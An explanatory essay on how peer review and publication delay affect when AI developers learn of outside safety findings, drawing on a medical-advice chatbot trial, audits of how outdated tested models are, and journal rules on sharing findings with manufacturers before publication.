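# Peer review, publication delay and telling AI developers about safety findings before they are public

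## How a safety finding reaches an AI developer

Researchers outside the AI companies test chatbots and other AI systems that are already on sale. They look for flaws, meaning any condition or behaviour that breaks a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. Academic researchers usually then submit a paper to a journal or conference, where independent experts examine it before publication. This peer review takes months, and the developers (the companies that build the systems) keep changing them in the meantime. How much of the publication delay comes from peer review, and does the delay stop developers from acting on the findings?

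In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The others used their usual sources at home, mostly web search. People with an LLM named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without one.

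The researchers collected their last data on 14 October 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 9 February 2026, 483 days later. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had since phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The same study became the lead example in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, a news article about research that is out of date by the day it appears. Spelled out, the complaint is an argument in four steps:

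1. Peer review takes months.
2. Developers learn of a finding only from its publication.
3. By then the developer has replaced the tested model.
4. So peer-reviewed safety research comes too late to act on.

The conclusion holds only if replacing a model also removes its flaws. The claim about how developers learn of findings is also weaker than it looks. Researchers have little control over how quickly a journal publishes or when a company releases its models, but any of them can write to the developer.

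### From submission to publication

Researchers can submit a manuscript to a journal at any time of year. An editor reads each one and rejects many immediately. The editor sends the rest to outside experts, usually two or three, who write reports on the methods and conclusions. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. Accepted papers have usually been revised at least once. After acceptance, the publisher edits the text, typesets it and puts it online.

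*Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy* (Phillips and Horn, 2025) collected the times that 57 journals publishing health policy research report about themselves. The median was 60.5 days from submission to the first decision after review, 198 days from submission to the final decision, and 25.5 days from acceptance to online publication. Not every journal reported every stage, so the medians do not strictly add up, but they suggest that the first round of review takes less than a third of the time to a final decision. The rest includes the time authors spend revising the manuscript. Highly selective journals were not much faster. Their median time to a first reviewed decision was 49 days, and the only two that reported their time to a final decision took 174 and 268 days.

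Figures for individual journals are similar. *BMC Medical Education* took a median of 193.5 days from submission to publication for 2,524 articles between 2019 and 2022, according to *Time to Publication in Medical Education Journals*. Other journals in the same comparison differed widely, with a median of 41 days at one and 327.5 at another. A small Spanish medical journal published accepted papers about 20 weeks after receiving them, according to *Anales del Sistema Sanitario de Navarra in 2025*. *Royal Society Open Science*, a general science journal, had 2025 medians of 19 days from submission to first decision (including quick rejections) and 184 days from submission to online publication, according to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*.

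Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which work to a fixed calendar. Everyone submits by the same deadline and hears on the same day, with one round of review in between. NeurIPS, one of the largest, closed submissions for 2026 on 6 May and released reviews on 22 July. Authors had a week from 27 July to discuss them with the reviewers, and decisions followed on 24 September, 141 days after the deadline. The main conference opens in Sydney on 8 December, 216 days after the deadline. The track for evaluations and datasets, which suits tests of AI systems, had the same dates for submission, reviews and decisions. A conference is therefore not much quicker than a journal, though it is more predictable. It is also less flexible, because researchers who finish their tests on 7 May must wait for another conference's deadline or for next year's. An essay on AI preprints from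 Bucknell University puts acceptance at the top conferences at 20–25% at best, so most papers are rejected and have to be submitted again elsewhere.

All of these measures start at submission, but the wait starts when the tests end. A study's publication lead time is the time from the end of testing to its first public appearance in any form. If *Nature Medicine* handled the medical-advice paper at the pace of the median health policy journal, review and production took about 224 of the 483 days, and the other 259 went on analysis, writing and perhaps an earlier submission elsewhere. This is a guess based on another group of journals, and the true split may be quite different, but it suggests that abolishing peer review would leave a good part of the delay in place. This is not the only long interval. BMJ (2026), on a page dated 15 May 2026, describes a study that tested five popular chatbots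 in February 2025.

### What a preprint changes

Authors can make a paper public before peer review is finished, or without it, by posting a preprint on a server such as arXiv, which physicists began using in 1991 to get around slow journals. The publication lead time then ends on the day the preprint is posted. The medical-advice study's 483 days are counted to the journal article, so its lead time would be shorter if a preprint was posted before then.

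Preprints have become the normal way to publish in AI. The Bucknell University essay gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper on it circulated for months before *Nature* published it in September 2025, and several groups were trying to reproduce the results within days of the preprint. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike when its reviewers judge which earlier work a 2025 submission should have been compared with. A developer whose staff follow the field will therefore often learn of a finding long before a journal publishes it.

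The drawback of a preprint is that nobody independent has checked the work. According to the essay, researchers cite preprints as settled fact, then cite one another, until a claim is treated as authoritative even though nobody has tested it. Informal scrutiny works well for results that others can rerun from public code, but poorly for results that depend on private data or undisclosed details.

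How much a safety finding needs peer review depends on who is reading it. A developer that receives the exact prompts and answers can run them on its own model the same day, so it has little need of a referee to confirm the flaw. Regulators, and hospitals deciding whether to recommend a chatbot, are less able to check the finding themselves. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. Some findings are also hard for the developer to confirm. To reproduce a gap between what an LLM can do alone and what people manage with its help, a company would have to recruit people, as Oxford researchers did for the *Nature Medicine* paper.

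### What a developer can change, and how fast

A fix is any change that reduces the flaw, and some kinds of fix take much longer than others. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and they are longer when a company does more testing before release.

The quickest fix is often to change the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes, and the new text applies to every conversation that starts afterwards. The fix is weak, however, because the model may follow the instruction only some of the time. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's answer and blocks or replaces it. Adding a rule to an existing filter can take hours, while building a new one that catches the bad answers without blocking many good ones takes days or weeks.

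Retraining changes the model itself. Developers can train an existing model further on examples of the right behaviour, which takes weeks including testing, or they can save the correction for the next major model, months away. A company can also restrict the product, for instance by switching off a feature or refusing a topic, or withdraw it. Either can happen as soon as managers decide, but the cost slows them down.

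The medical-advice study found some flaws that a developer could fix quickly and others that would take longer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency department. Within days, a developer could have added a filter that sends anyone with a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck to emergency care. But Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. A filter can't fix that, because it can only act on symptoms the user mentions. The model has to ask about the others, as a doctor would, and teaching it to do so is mostly a job for training. OpenAI told reporters that the models now behind ChatGPT ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version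 did, The Star reports. This doesn't show that the study prompted the change, but it does show that OpenAI was working on the same weakness and measuring it. Such measurements are another way for a developer to learn of a flaw without waiting for a journal.

The same case shows how quickly a developer can replace its models. Within seventeen months of the last test session, OpenAI had phased out GPT-4o and ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2, the version that Axios names. The public knows the product as "ChatGPT", and that name stayed the same throughout, but it covers a series of snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of the model. Researchers test a particular snapshot.

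Meta released the weights of Llama 3, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download a copy and keep running it. Bean and colleagues chose it because it seemed the most likely base for specialised medical models. Meta can release a successor, but it cannot retrain or recall the copies on other people's machines. A tested model of this kind may therefore still be in use after its developer has replaced it.

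### An invented finding, day by day

The following case and its release schedule are invented, but the other durations come from the medians and dates above. A company sells a chatbot that runs on Model A. On day 0, researchers finish testing the chatbot and find that when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, it calculates the dose of fever medicine as if the number were in kilograms. The resulting dose is more than twice the correct amount. The company releases Model B on day 90 and a new model every 120 days after that, so Model C comes out on day 210 and Model D on day 330.

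The researchers privately report the finding to the company on day 7. On day 60, they post a preprint and submit the paper, either to a conference that follows the NeurIPS calendar and has a conveniently timed deadline, or to a journal with the median times that Phillips and Horn found.

| Route | Day on which the developer could know | Model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 7 | A |
| Preprint | 60 | A |
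| Conference paper, presented | 276 | C |
| Journal article, online | 284 | C |

With the private report, the company can confirm the error on day 7 and have a filter on children's doses running a few days later. It then has 83 days to make sure that Model B handles pounds correctly before anyone buys it. If the company first learns of the error from the preprint, it has 30 days, which is enough to add the filter and test Model B but perhaps not enough for new training.

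Now suppose that the researchers tell nobody and wait for the journal. By the time the paper appears, parents have been asking about doses for 284 days. The company has released and replaced Model B with no reason to check it for the error, because nobody there knew about it. The four-step argument describes this situation, and the delay has done real damage. Even so, the company can type the same questions into Model C on day 284. If the dose is still wrong, the finding is late but still gives the company plenty to act on.

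The example raises two questions that the four-step argument treats as one. The first is when the developer can learn of the finding, and the answer is the earliest date in the table. Peer review delays this only if the researchers choose to say nothing until publication. They can instead tell the company first and publish later, on a date agreed with the company or set by a known deadline. This practice is called coordinated disclosure.

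The other question is whether the finding still applies when it becomes public. That depends on whether the flaw persists in newer models, which can't be determined from an early email to the developer or from the number of days since the newest tested model came out (the evaluation lag). A company that heard on day 7 may have fixed the flaw before the journal article appears, while a company that heard nothing may be selling its third model with the same flaw. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until someone reruns the test on the current model.

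The medical-advice study is still open in this second sense. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. Their results give some reason for doubt. The three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, so they had little medical knowledge left to gain, and performance dropped when they conversed with people. OpenAI responded with internal data on how often its models make common mistakes, but finding out whether the gap has closed would require repeating the experiment with people.

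## How old the tested models are when a study appears, and when that matters

According to the third step of the argument, the developer has replaced the tested model by the time a study appears. Researchers checked this in three audits of published papers in 2026 and found it mostly true. Dates alone don't establish the fourth step, that the study then comes too late to act on. A developer that answers criticism with "that was an older model" has shown that the result is old, but the result may still be true of the product on sale.

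### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure is calendar age. For a published study this is the evaluation lag, the time from the release of the newest tested model to publication. It has two parts:

evaluation lag = age of the model when testing ends + publication lead time

The newest model in the Oxford study of health advice was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The researchers finished testing five months later, and the journal article appeared almost sixteen months after that. The evaluation lag was about 21 months, and three quarters of it came after the last test.

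Another measure is generations, the number of successors released since the tested model. Iacono (2026) points out in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that two models can both be 200 days old but be very different numbers of releases behind the newest in their families.

Researchers can also measure how much less capable the tested model is than the best one available, which they call the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, much as exam boards do with questions and candidates. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) subtracts the score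 of the best model that a paper tested from the score of the best model available on the day of the test. A single score means nothing by itself, but the gaps between scores are comparable. Across four pairs of models one major generation apart, the average gap was about 12 points.

These measures can give different results. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, as part of the same generation, but Opus has the higher score, so a study of Sonnet was behind the frontier from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are several version numbers apart, but their scores differ by only 7.9 points, less than the average difference between generations. A model whose developer has stopped releasing successors keeps getting older but does not fall any generations behind in its own family.

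None of the three is a measure of safety. Epoch's index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and multi-step work with tools. A model that scores ten points higher on it may be better, worse or no different at recognising a brain haemorrhage from a vague description.

### What the audits found

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for work published between January 2023 and June 2026 on large language models. They found 11,628 records and could calculate an evaluation lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the spring of 2026.

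Some of this rise was to be expected. A model that gets no more updates becomes one quarter older every quarter, so the lag would have grown even if researchers had never changed their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of models. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters. It actually grew by 0.329 per quarter. The share of the ageing that researchers offset by moving to newer models is

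1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

Medical researchers do switch to newer models, then, but at little more than half the speed that would keep the lag constant.

The figure of 6.08 quarters is rough. The records include reviews and commentaries, which test no models and often discuss old ones. The search for model names covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed models named only in a paper's methods section. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also assume that a paper naming a model, such as GPT-4, tested the latest release of it available when the paper came out. When they assumed the earliest release instead, the lag grew twice as fast.

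Gringras and Salahshoor did a broader audit. They started with 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other fields. They could calculate the index gap for 12,668 papers. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier at the time, slightly less than a full generation. About one paper in six tested the best model available. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

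The main weakness is that most papers don't report when the tests took place. Of the 4,766 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap depends heavily on this assumption. It is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, but 3.83 if they took place a year earlier, when the best models were weaker.

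For the 746 papers with a known test date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so 10.45 points corresponds to roughly ten months of progress and 3.52 points to between three and four months. The smaller figure may not hold for all papers, because those that give a test date are not typical. In medicine 28% of papers gave one, but in coding only 5% did. Many authors also write only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor count as GPT-3.5, an early model behind the product. A rule that takes the date into account lowers the median from 10.45 to 9.01 points. The typical paper therefore tests a model behind the frontier, by anything from a third of a generation to slightly more than one.

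The frontier may also be the wrong comparison for users of a free chatbot or a hospital's own system, which often runs a cheaper model. A study of that model is more relevant to them than a study of the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the analysis against a frontier of affordable models but lacked the historical prices.

Iacono looked closely at 40 papers that came out between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the paper appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 papers, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family, but only three papers clearly reran some of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the papers by hand for variety, with an AI system's help, over two days. There was no fixed search and no second person checked the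 coding, so the audit can't be used to estimate how common old models are across the field.

### Whether peer review is the cause

The difference between 395 and 56 days may not be the effect of peer review, because the figures come from different papers, whose authors may have chosen different models. Three of Iacono's preprints went online on the same day in July 2026 without any delay from peer review, and their newest models were already between 455 and 722 days old. A better test would follow the same papers from preprint to journal.

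Bin Tareaf and colleagues found an even larger difference between kinds of study. The median randomised trial appeared 21 months after the release of its newest model, the same gap as in the Oxford study, while the median preprint appeared three months after. The difference disappeared among studies of model families that were still getting new releases in 2024 or later, where randomised trials were 0.02 quarters behind the reference group, give or take about half a quarter. Randomised trials were much more likely to have tested a family that its developer no longer updated (62%, against 16% of preprints). Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes from the models researchers choose, not from how long careful research takes.

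Their evidence is weaker than that. They acknowledge that only 22 randomised trials tested a model family still in development. Their measure also gives the same lag to two papers that name GPT-4 and appear in the same month, even if one is based on tests from the month before and the other on tests from two years earlier, because it counts both as tests of the latest GPT-4 release. The method therefore can't detect a slow trial within a family that is still being updated.

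A model family that has since been discontinued may have been a reasonable choice when the study began. A team that started a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a current model. If the paper came out in 2025, the audit counts it among studies of discontinued families because the project took so long.

Some researchers seem to test old models by choice, not just because of publication delay. Gringras and Salahshoor found 33 papers published in the first months of 2026 that explicitly named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 as the best model tested. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and peer review doesn't ordinarily take three years. Price may be one reason, since a frontier model that reasons at length before answering can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as a simpler model from the same company.

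In the abstract of their first version, dated April 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor wrote that the time taken by peer review would explain about a quarter of the gap. They dropped this estimate from the September 2026 version, where they write that general figures on publication delay cannot show how much of the gap the delay caused. They list slow publication, the cost of access and incomplete reporting as possible causes, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

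The later position is right, as their own figures show. The median gap between the tested models and the frontier on the day of publication is 14.84 points. If testing ended 180 days before publication, 10.45 points of that gap already existed on the day of the test, and the rest, about 30%, arose between testing and publication. If testing ended a year before publication, the share that arose in between is about 74%. These shares are rough because medians don't subtract exactly. Until more authors report when they ran their tests, nobody can tell which share is correct. Even the correct share would include the time for analysis and writing as well as review.

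The question is easier to answer for a single study with known dates. Most of the Oxford study's 21 months came after testing, so a faster journal would have helped. When a study begins with a three-year-old model, the solution is to start with a newer one.

### One name, several models

All three audits depend on knowing which model researchers tested, but a model's name often doesn't identify it, because the snapshot behind the name changes. Researchers call this model version drift. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 snapshots. A 2023 paper that reports a result for "GPT-4" could describe either snapshot.

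Zhang was responding to a review of language models in mental health care, which pooled four studies under "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5". Each group may have covered several models, so the average for "GPT-4" might not match any system that a clinician could use. Publication dates rule out later snapshots, since a paper from September 2023 can't have used one from November 2023, but they don't identify which model was tested.

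Good records would solve most of this, but they are uncommon. Only 7 of Iacono's 40 papers identified a dated model snapshot or something equally exact. In the medical audit, half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, a lower rate than for any other kind of experiment.

Even an exact model name may not show what a study tested, because the product around a model may include web search, tools, filters and a program that decides which model answers. Iacono calls changes to these parts "system distance". In Iacono's example, Anthropic reported that when a request to its Claude Fable 5 model triggered a safeguard, an older model, Opus 4.8, might answer instead. Researchers who put dangerous questions to Fable 5 could therefore record another model's answers without realising it.

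A model can change while keeping the same name, so a flaw that researchers found in "ChatGPT" in March may be gone by June without any announcement, or a later change may have brought it back. If the paper doesn't give a model snapshot or test date, the developer can't easily reproduce the result, and outsiders can't judge the claim that the model has changed since. The developer is best placed to work out which version was running because it has its own release records, but it needs the researchers to tell it when they ran the test.

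### Which conclusions outlast a model

Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that someone may release a system a week after publication that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". Outperforming a result is different from invalidating it. A new system's better score leaves the old measurement correct, though it may affect the conclusion the researchers drew from it.

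Claim currency is how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and products around it have changed. Iacono illustrates it with two statements based on the same experiment. The statement that GPT-4o scored 68% when queried in September 2024 will always be true, but the statement that large language models score 68% may be false after the next release.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general from tests of particular models, and the share is rising. So critics who complain about old models have a point about many papers, even when the tests were sound.

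Scores and rankings go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported about 45% fewer factual errors for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o on questions typical of its users, and a gain of 11 points on a medical benchmark between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Iacono warns that such company comparisons also involve changes in prompts and tools, so they don't measure the effect of the new model alone. They still show that one model's error rate is a poor guide to the next model's. Refusal rates go out of date just as quickly. If researchers find that a chatbot answers 30% of requests for dangerous instructions, a new filter can make that figure obsolete without any change to the model.

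A model can keep failing in the same way even after its failure rate changes. For example, an updated model may make fewer errors but still make them because it accepts whatever figures a user supplies. In such cases, Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures instead of repeating every test.

Findings about people usually change even more slowly. Releasing a new model doesn't teach patients which symptoms to mention, but better questions from the model can make up for what they leave out, so these findings still depend partly on the technology. Iacono presents the classification as a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how long each kind of claim lasts. The classification is still a better guide than the model's age alone, because one paper can contain several claims that go out of date at different speeds.

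### The Oxford study and the "older model" reply

The Oxford study contains claims of all these sorts. It was a randomised trial, in which chance decided which group each participant joined. The groups were alike apart from the help they had, so a large difference in results is probably due to that help. The researchers also preregistered the study, which means they recorded their plans in advance and couldn't quietly pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

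Axios reported that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that participants had worked with only three specific models. It added that OpenAI and Meta had since released successors to theirs, and that Cohere's Command R+ gets far less attention than Claude or Gemini. Besides being old, the models were not the ones most people use, which would have been a problem even if the paper had appeared the day after testing. This second objection is weak for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had offered in the free version of ChatGPT since May 2024, and stronger for Command R+.

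In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter agrees with part of the objection. He tells his own students not to bother ranking models that will be obsolete before anyone reads the paper. But he considers the Oxford study one of the best he has read recently, because its value doesn't depend on the ranking. The table lists three of its results, which he treats separately, and what we can learn from each about newer models.

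| Result | What it tells us about newer models |
|---|---|
| People did better with GPT-4o than with Command R+ | Almost nothing: the order of their successors may differ |
| People with any of the three models did worse than people without one | The task was far from solved in 2024; newer models may do better, but someone has to show it |
| All three models did much better alone than with a person describing the case | Probably the most: models from three companies had the same weakness |

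Reiter gives these success rates for naming a relevant condition: 42–54% with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3, 34–40% with Command R+ and 55–67% without a model. Bean and colleagues report a rate under 34.5% for people who used a model. Reiter's ranges for the models are mostly above that, so the exact levels should be read with caution, but the order is the same.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the "older model" reply. A newer model normally has more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. If three models trained separately by different companies all had this difficulty, it is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o. Reiter thinks a shared failure may point to a basic limit of the technology at the time. It doesn't prove that the limit is still there, because models from the same period can share a weakness that the whole industry later corrects.

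When Reiter wrote his assessment, the newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.4. He accepted that it might do better than GPT-4o but insisted that anyone claiming this needs solid experimental data. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions covers only the model's side of the conversation. A person can answer six questions and still decide to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage, so the figure doesn't show what people conclude at the end, which is what Bean and colleagues measured.

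### What a developer has to show

The reply succeeds only if the developer reruns the same test on its current product and shows that the flaw is gone. A higher score on some other test isn't enough. The models in the Oxford study already did well on their own, so a better result on a medical exam would be almost no evidence of how well people do when they use them.

The developer can't save time by having a second language model play the patient, either. The Oxford researchers also tried this, and Reiter concluded from their results that simulated users can't replace real ones.

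The rerun also needs a new control group without a chatbot. People have had more practice with chatbots since 2024, and Google now puts AI-written summaries above many search results, so the old control group is no longer a fair comparison. The developer should test the product as the public gets it, with its filters and system prompt, and publish the model snapshot and the dates. Otherwise, readers will face the same uncertainty after the next update.

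A rerun like this is affordable. If the Oxford researchers divided their 1,298 participants evenly, each of the four groups had about 325 people. A developer testing only its own product needs two groups, or about 650 people. With success rates around 40%, and counting one case per person, that is enough to measure the difference between the groups to within about 7.5 percentage points either way. In Reiter's figures, the midpoint of the range for GPT-4o is 13 points below the midpoint for the control group. Two groups of this size would be enough to detect a gap that large if it still existed.

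If people using the current ChatGPT do as well as people without it, or better, OpenAI could fairly say that the study no longer describes its product, at least for these scenarios. That would not show the same for Meta's or Cohere's models, and it would not help anyone who uses a copy of Llama 3. If the model does better alone but people do no better with its help, OpenAI could not fairly make this claim, however much the model has improved.

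Other findings are much easier to check. Axios also mentions a study led by a Brown University researcher, which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The team had prompted GPT-3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Haiku and other models, many of them now outdated. A developer can run the same prompts on its current model in an afternoon, although experts would need longer to judge the answers. If a company has the prompts and replies only that the model was old, it has skipped an easy test.

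The same standard applies to researchers. Neither the Oxford results nor a new version number establishes whether today's ChatGPT gives people bad health advice. Without a rerun, how much to rely on an old result should depend on the claim. It would be unwise to quote GPT-4o's success rate for a model several releases later, and equally unwise for a hospital to assume that, because the product has a new model, patients have learned to describe their symptoms or the chatbot now prompts them to.

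Researchers can also prevent some of these disputes before publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that newer models can be swapped in while the scenarios and scoring stay fixed. If a paper is already under review, researchers could wait until the journal accepts it, then rerun a small sample of the prompts that produced failures on the newest model. A few dozen prompts would show whether the most dangerous answers still occur, though they would not replace a trial with people.

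## What journals and conferences allow authors to tell a developer before publication

A private report lets a developer start on a fix as early as possible, but some researchers hesitate to send one because they think a journal will then refuse their paper. This fear is mostly mistaken while the paper is in preparation or under review, though it has some basis once a medical journal has accepted the paper. At two leading computer security conferences, reviewers can instead reject a paper if its authors did not warn the developer.

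Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three restrictions that bind different people.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-publication rule | Authors | Submitting findings that are already public elsewhere |
| Press embargo | Journalists who accept an advance copy, and often the authors | News coverage before a set hour |
| Reviewer confidentiality | Editors and reviewers | Passing on a manuscript or anything in it |

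As described here, none of these covers an email from the authors to a developer. But many journals attach further conditions to accepted papers, and some affect what authors can tell a company.

### The Ingelfinger rule

The best-known rule against prior publication dates from 1969, when Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that the journal would consider only articles "contributed for publication solely in this journal" (quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*). According to Resnik's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, Ingelfinger wanted the journal's articles to be original and wanted to deter researchers from skipping peer review and taking their results straight to the public.

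Many other medical journals adopted the Ingelfinger rule, and it caused a long dispute. According to Altman (1996) in *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*, critics complained that the rule restricted the free flow of information. Its defenders answered that early information may be wrong because nobody has reviewed the paper yet. If a drug is harming patients, each week of secrecy lets the harm continue, but a false alarm can lead patients to stop taking a drug they need.

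However, the argument was about news coverage. In *The Ingelfinger rule*, an editorial in the same journal, Relman (1981) described the policy as a way to discourage reports of research in medical newspapers and the popular media before the journal published it. He thought some critics had misunderstood it. In a later version, which AHCJ also quotes, the journal told authors that it reviewed papers on the understanding that nobody had published their substance, pictures or tables. The journal made exceptions for abstracts from scientific meetings and for news reports based only on public talks there, though it discouraged press conferences.

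Even the stricter wording applies to publication, and emailing a company isn't publication. Yet AHCJ says the rule makes some researchers hesitate to share details of a study before a peer-reviewed journal prints it. That is an observation by journalists, not a measurement of how often researchers have kept quiet about a danger.

### What medical editors say about manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had the same worry in the 1990s and asked the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) to address it. The committee is a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals follow voluntarily. Richard Glass, a committee member and deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, explained in a December 1998 note that authors were sometimes afraid of losing their publication if they first reported a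 public health hazard to the media or a government agency. The committee therefore approved a new paragraph to encourage them to report urgent hazards in time.

The paragraph is still there, in slightly different words, in ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications*. It begins with a warning: many journals forbid authors to share the findings of an accepted but unpublished paper with the media, government agencies or manufacturers. ICMJE then says that sharing may be justified if the paper describes one of the following:

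- a major advance in treatment
- a reportable disease, meaning one that doctors must notify to the health authorities
- a public health hazard, such as serious adverse effects of drugs, vaccines, other biological products or medical devices

Sharing for these reasons should not put publication at risk, but the authors should discuss it with the editor and get the editor's agreement in advance "when possible". Those two words, which were not in the 1998 version, matter if the editor is away and the danger is immediate. ICMJE does not list what the editor needs to know, but a useful message would describe the danger, name the recipients and say which findings the authors want to send and when. The current edition, ICMJE's *Recommendations* (2026), dates from January, and the committee did not list the paragraph on this kind of sharing among its changes.

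The ICMJE paragraph gives drugs and devices only as examples of what can cause a public health hazard, so it could cover a general chatbot even if regulators don't class it as a medical device. But ICMJE wrote it with drugs and devices in mind, and how it applies to AI is not obvious. If a widely used chatbot tells people with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, an editor should have no difficulty calling that a hazard. The case would be harder to make for a chatbot that is slightly less accurate than a web search, and still harder for one that gives bad legal advice.

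The paragraph also only allows authors to tell the manufacturer and doesn't require them to. Glass points out that *JAMA* had gone further in one respect. Since 1994 it had told authors who submitted manuscripts about adverse reactions to drugs or devices that they should also report the reactions to the relevant government agency. That instruction applied from submission, but it covered telling the agency, not the company.

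### A manuscript still under review

ICMJE's paragraph on manufacturers covers accepted papers but doesn't mention manuscripts still under review. A cautious author might reason that if many journals forbid sharing after acceptance, they must also forbid it before.

The rest of the ICMJE recommendations suggest that authors may tell a developer before publication. ICMJE says that prior publication may include releasing information in the public domain, which a confidential email doesn't do. It also allows for preprints posted during peer review. The developer and the public can read a preprint at the same time, so a journal that accepts preprints has little reason to object when authors tell only the developer about a flaw.

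Some journals restrict what authors may say during review. ICMJE's *Journals and the Media* suggests that editors ask authors not to publicise their work while the journal is considering it. A private report is not publicity, but it could lead to publicity if the company issued a statement about the findings. Authors can reduce this risk by asking the company to keep the report confidential until publication. Journals can also set stricter terms, and ICMJE tells authors to read each journal's instructions as well as its own recommendations.

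The difference between review and acceptance matters because most of the waiting happens before acceptance. If Phillips and Horn's medians are typical, ICMJE's paragraph applies to only about a ninth of a paper's time at the journal. In the invented fever medicine case, the researchers sent their private report about eight months before the journal would have accepted the paper.

### Preprints and embargoes

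Despite the history of the Ingelfinger rule, ICMJE says that a preprint does not prevent a journal from considering the full paper. Authors must tell the journal about the preprint and provide a link to it. They should not update the preprint with changes made in response to the journal's reviewers, or post the published article on the preprint server.

ICMJE warns that a preprint can affect a journal's interest in a paper or the priority it gives the paper. A researcher hoping for a prestigious journal may therefore have a reason to hold a preprint back, even though the rules allow it. A private report to the developer doesn't carry this risk, because the findings stay unpublished and the journal can still be the first to print them.

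In a public health emergency, ICMJE says authors should release information with immediate implications for public health without worrying that this will rule out later publication, and it encourages editors to give priority to authors who have done so. But public health officials have to declare the emergency. Researchers who find an alarming flaw in a chatbot can't declare one themselves, so in most AI cases they would have to rely on the rules for preprints and hazards.

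A press embargo is a much shorter restriction. The Council of Science Editors' *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media* describes it as an agreement in which a news organisation gets early access to a paper and holds its story until a set time. The council considers three to five days reasonable. Most medical journals give reporters copies a few days ahead, according to AHCJ. So a press embargo can't explain a delay of many months, and it isn't meant to give a manufacturer time for repairs. A reporter may ask the developer for comment during those days, but a developer that first learns of a flaw this way has time to do little more than write a statement and perhaps add a filter.

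ICMJE defends embargoes because they keep reporters from rushing to beat competitors and because some medical findings can move financial markets. It acknowledges the criticism that embargoes serve journals' interests and slow the spread of information, but thinks the benefits are greater. Embargoes rely on trust and are not formally enforced. If a finding is so urgent that doctors and the public must hear it before publication, ICMJE wants public health authorities to decide on its release. It says editors who agree that the finding is urgent should lift their journals' limits on publicity.

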